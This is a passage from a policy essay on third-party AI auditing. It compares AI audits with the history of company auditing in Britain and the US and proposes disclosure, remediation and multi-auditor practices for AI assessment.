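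Waiting for standards isn't really an option. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work as already under way, though fragmented and largely ad hoc. Legislators are also in a hurry. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that California's governor wanted action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large AI developers.

But the argument from experience works only if auditors share what they learn. If a firm audits 40 CV tools under confidentiality agreements, it gains experience, but its competitors and the standards committee learn nothing from those audits. *Null Compliance* observes that New York's audit requirement created a market for auditors. The requirement also made some of their methods public, so researchers could discover that auditors disagreed about which groups to compare.

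The argument supports trying out methods and reporting the results, but not selling a seal of approval based on a method the auditor is still trying out, though some sellers of audits would like it to.

### How company auditing got its rules

Company auditing went through all of this over more than 150 years. The dates below come from both Britain and the United States because each country took some of the steps first.

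| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1844 | Parliament requires British registered companies to appoint auditors, who need no qualifications |
| 1854 | Edinburgh's accountants receive a royal charter for their new professional society |
| 1856 | Parliament makes company audits optional |
| 1880 | The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales receives its charter |
| 1896 | New York State begins licensing certified public accountants |
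| 1900 | Britain makes company audits compulsory again |
| 1933–34 | The US Congress passes securities laws that lead to compulsory audits for public companies |
| 1939 | American accountants tighten their audit procedures after the McKesson & Robbins fraud |
| 1948 | Members of the American accountants' institute approve general auditing standards |
| 2002 | Congress creates a public overseer for auditors after the collapse of Enron |

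Financial auditing was routine for public companies long before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Cen and Alur credit with making it commonplace. The act's larger contribution was supervision of the auditors.

The history of financial auditing mostly supports starting audits before standards exist. Parliament ordered audits a decade before accountants had a chartered society and about a century before the profession had general written standards. That is a precedent for Illinois, which has ordered audits of AI developers without defining who is qualified to do them.

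But Britain dropped its first audit requirement after 12 years and took another 44 to restore a general one. Some of the most important rules came only after investors had lost money. Executives at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory in warehouses that didn't exist. The auditors hadn't inspected the inventory because normal practice didn't require it. From 1939, American auditors were supposed to observe inventory counts and contact the client's debtors directly.

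One can read that episode as a success for learning by experience, or as evidence that auditors worked for nearly a century without an obvious precaution. Both readings seem fair. Auditors did not adopt the rule from experience alone, but only after a scandal made its absence embarrassing.

### Where the comparison fails

Victorian auditors had a big advantage over AI auditors because they had an agreed unit, the pound, and a method, double-entry bookkeeping, that merchants had used for centuries. Two auditors might disagree about what an old machine was worth, but they would get the same total when they counted the money in a safe. AI auditors have no common unit for harm, so they can't add together an impact ratio of 0.67, a successful attack on a chatbot and a poorly guarded set of model weights.

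AI also changes too fast for a slow sequence of reforms. A rule about counting warehouse stock remained useful for decades, while tests written for chatbots fell behind within a few years. This weakens the case for waiting for a complete standard and the case for relying on experience, since both the standard and the experience may be based on last year's systems.

Company audits and AI audits also protect different people. Company auditors worked mainly for shareholders, who could lose money if the accounts were false and could vote on who checked them. An applicant rejected by a CV tool doesn't choose the vendor's auditor and may not know the tool exists. So the pressure that slowly improved company audits is weaker for AI audits, at least for harms that fall on outsiders.

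Learning from scandals may also be more dangerous in AI than in finance. Enron's investors and employees lost a great deal, but the financial system survived and new rules followed. If frontier AI developers are right about the dangers of their own products, the first serious audit failure could cause damage that no later rule would repair. This is a reason to begin auditing them soon, but also not to treat an experimental audit as permission to release a dangerous model.

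### When an early audit helps

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology on 15 September 2026, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva set out eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. They warn that a badly built system could miss the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than people. They give New York's hiring law as an example of a mandate that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

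Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Rubio-Licht in an interview that tests need to be supported by measurement standards, channels for telling the relevant outsiders when a system fails, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

Only the first of those four has to wait for better science. A legislature, or even a large customer, could write the other three into a law or contract today. For example, an employer leasing a CV tool could require the auditor to send any failed result to every customer within 30 days. The contract could give the vendor 90 days to correct the fault or withdraw the tool, after which a second auditor would repeat the test on CVs that the vendor hadn't seen. None of this requires agreement on the best measure of fairness, as long as the contract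 names one.

Because the criteria aren't settled, auditors should also report what they measured instead of just concluding that "the tool is fair." A finding such as "the women's selection rate was 0.67 of the men's among 400 applicants in March" will still be useful if the profession later changes the threshold. If the report also names the version tested and the gaps in the evidence, a later auditor can find out whether anything improved.

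Using more than one auditor would help too, if the client can afford it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks frontier companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. If two auditors reach different verdicts on the same model, the developer may be annoyed, but a standards committee can see which question it needs to settle.

Official audits also shouldn't crowd out uninvited ones. If Buolamwini and Gebru had needed the three companies' consent, the companies could have refused. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial investigators need to be free to set the scope of an inquiry and describe the results as they see fit, partly to put outside pressure on companies. Birhane and colleagues found that such investigators often lack access and legal protection, and that companies may retaliate against them.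 A legislature that orders paid audits could protect independent researchers in the same bill.
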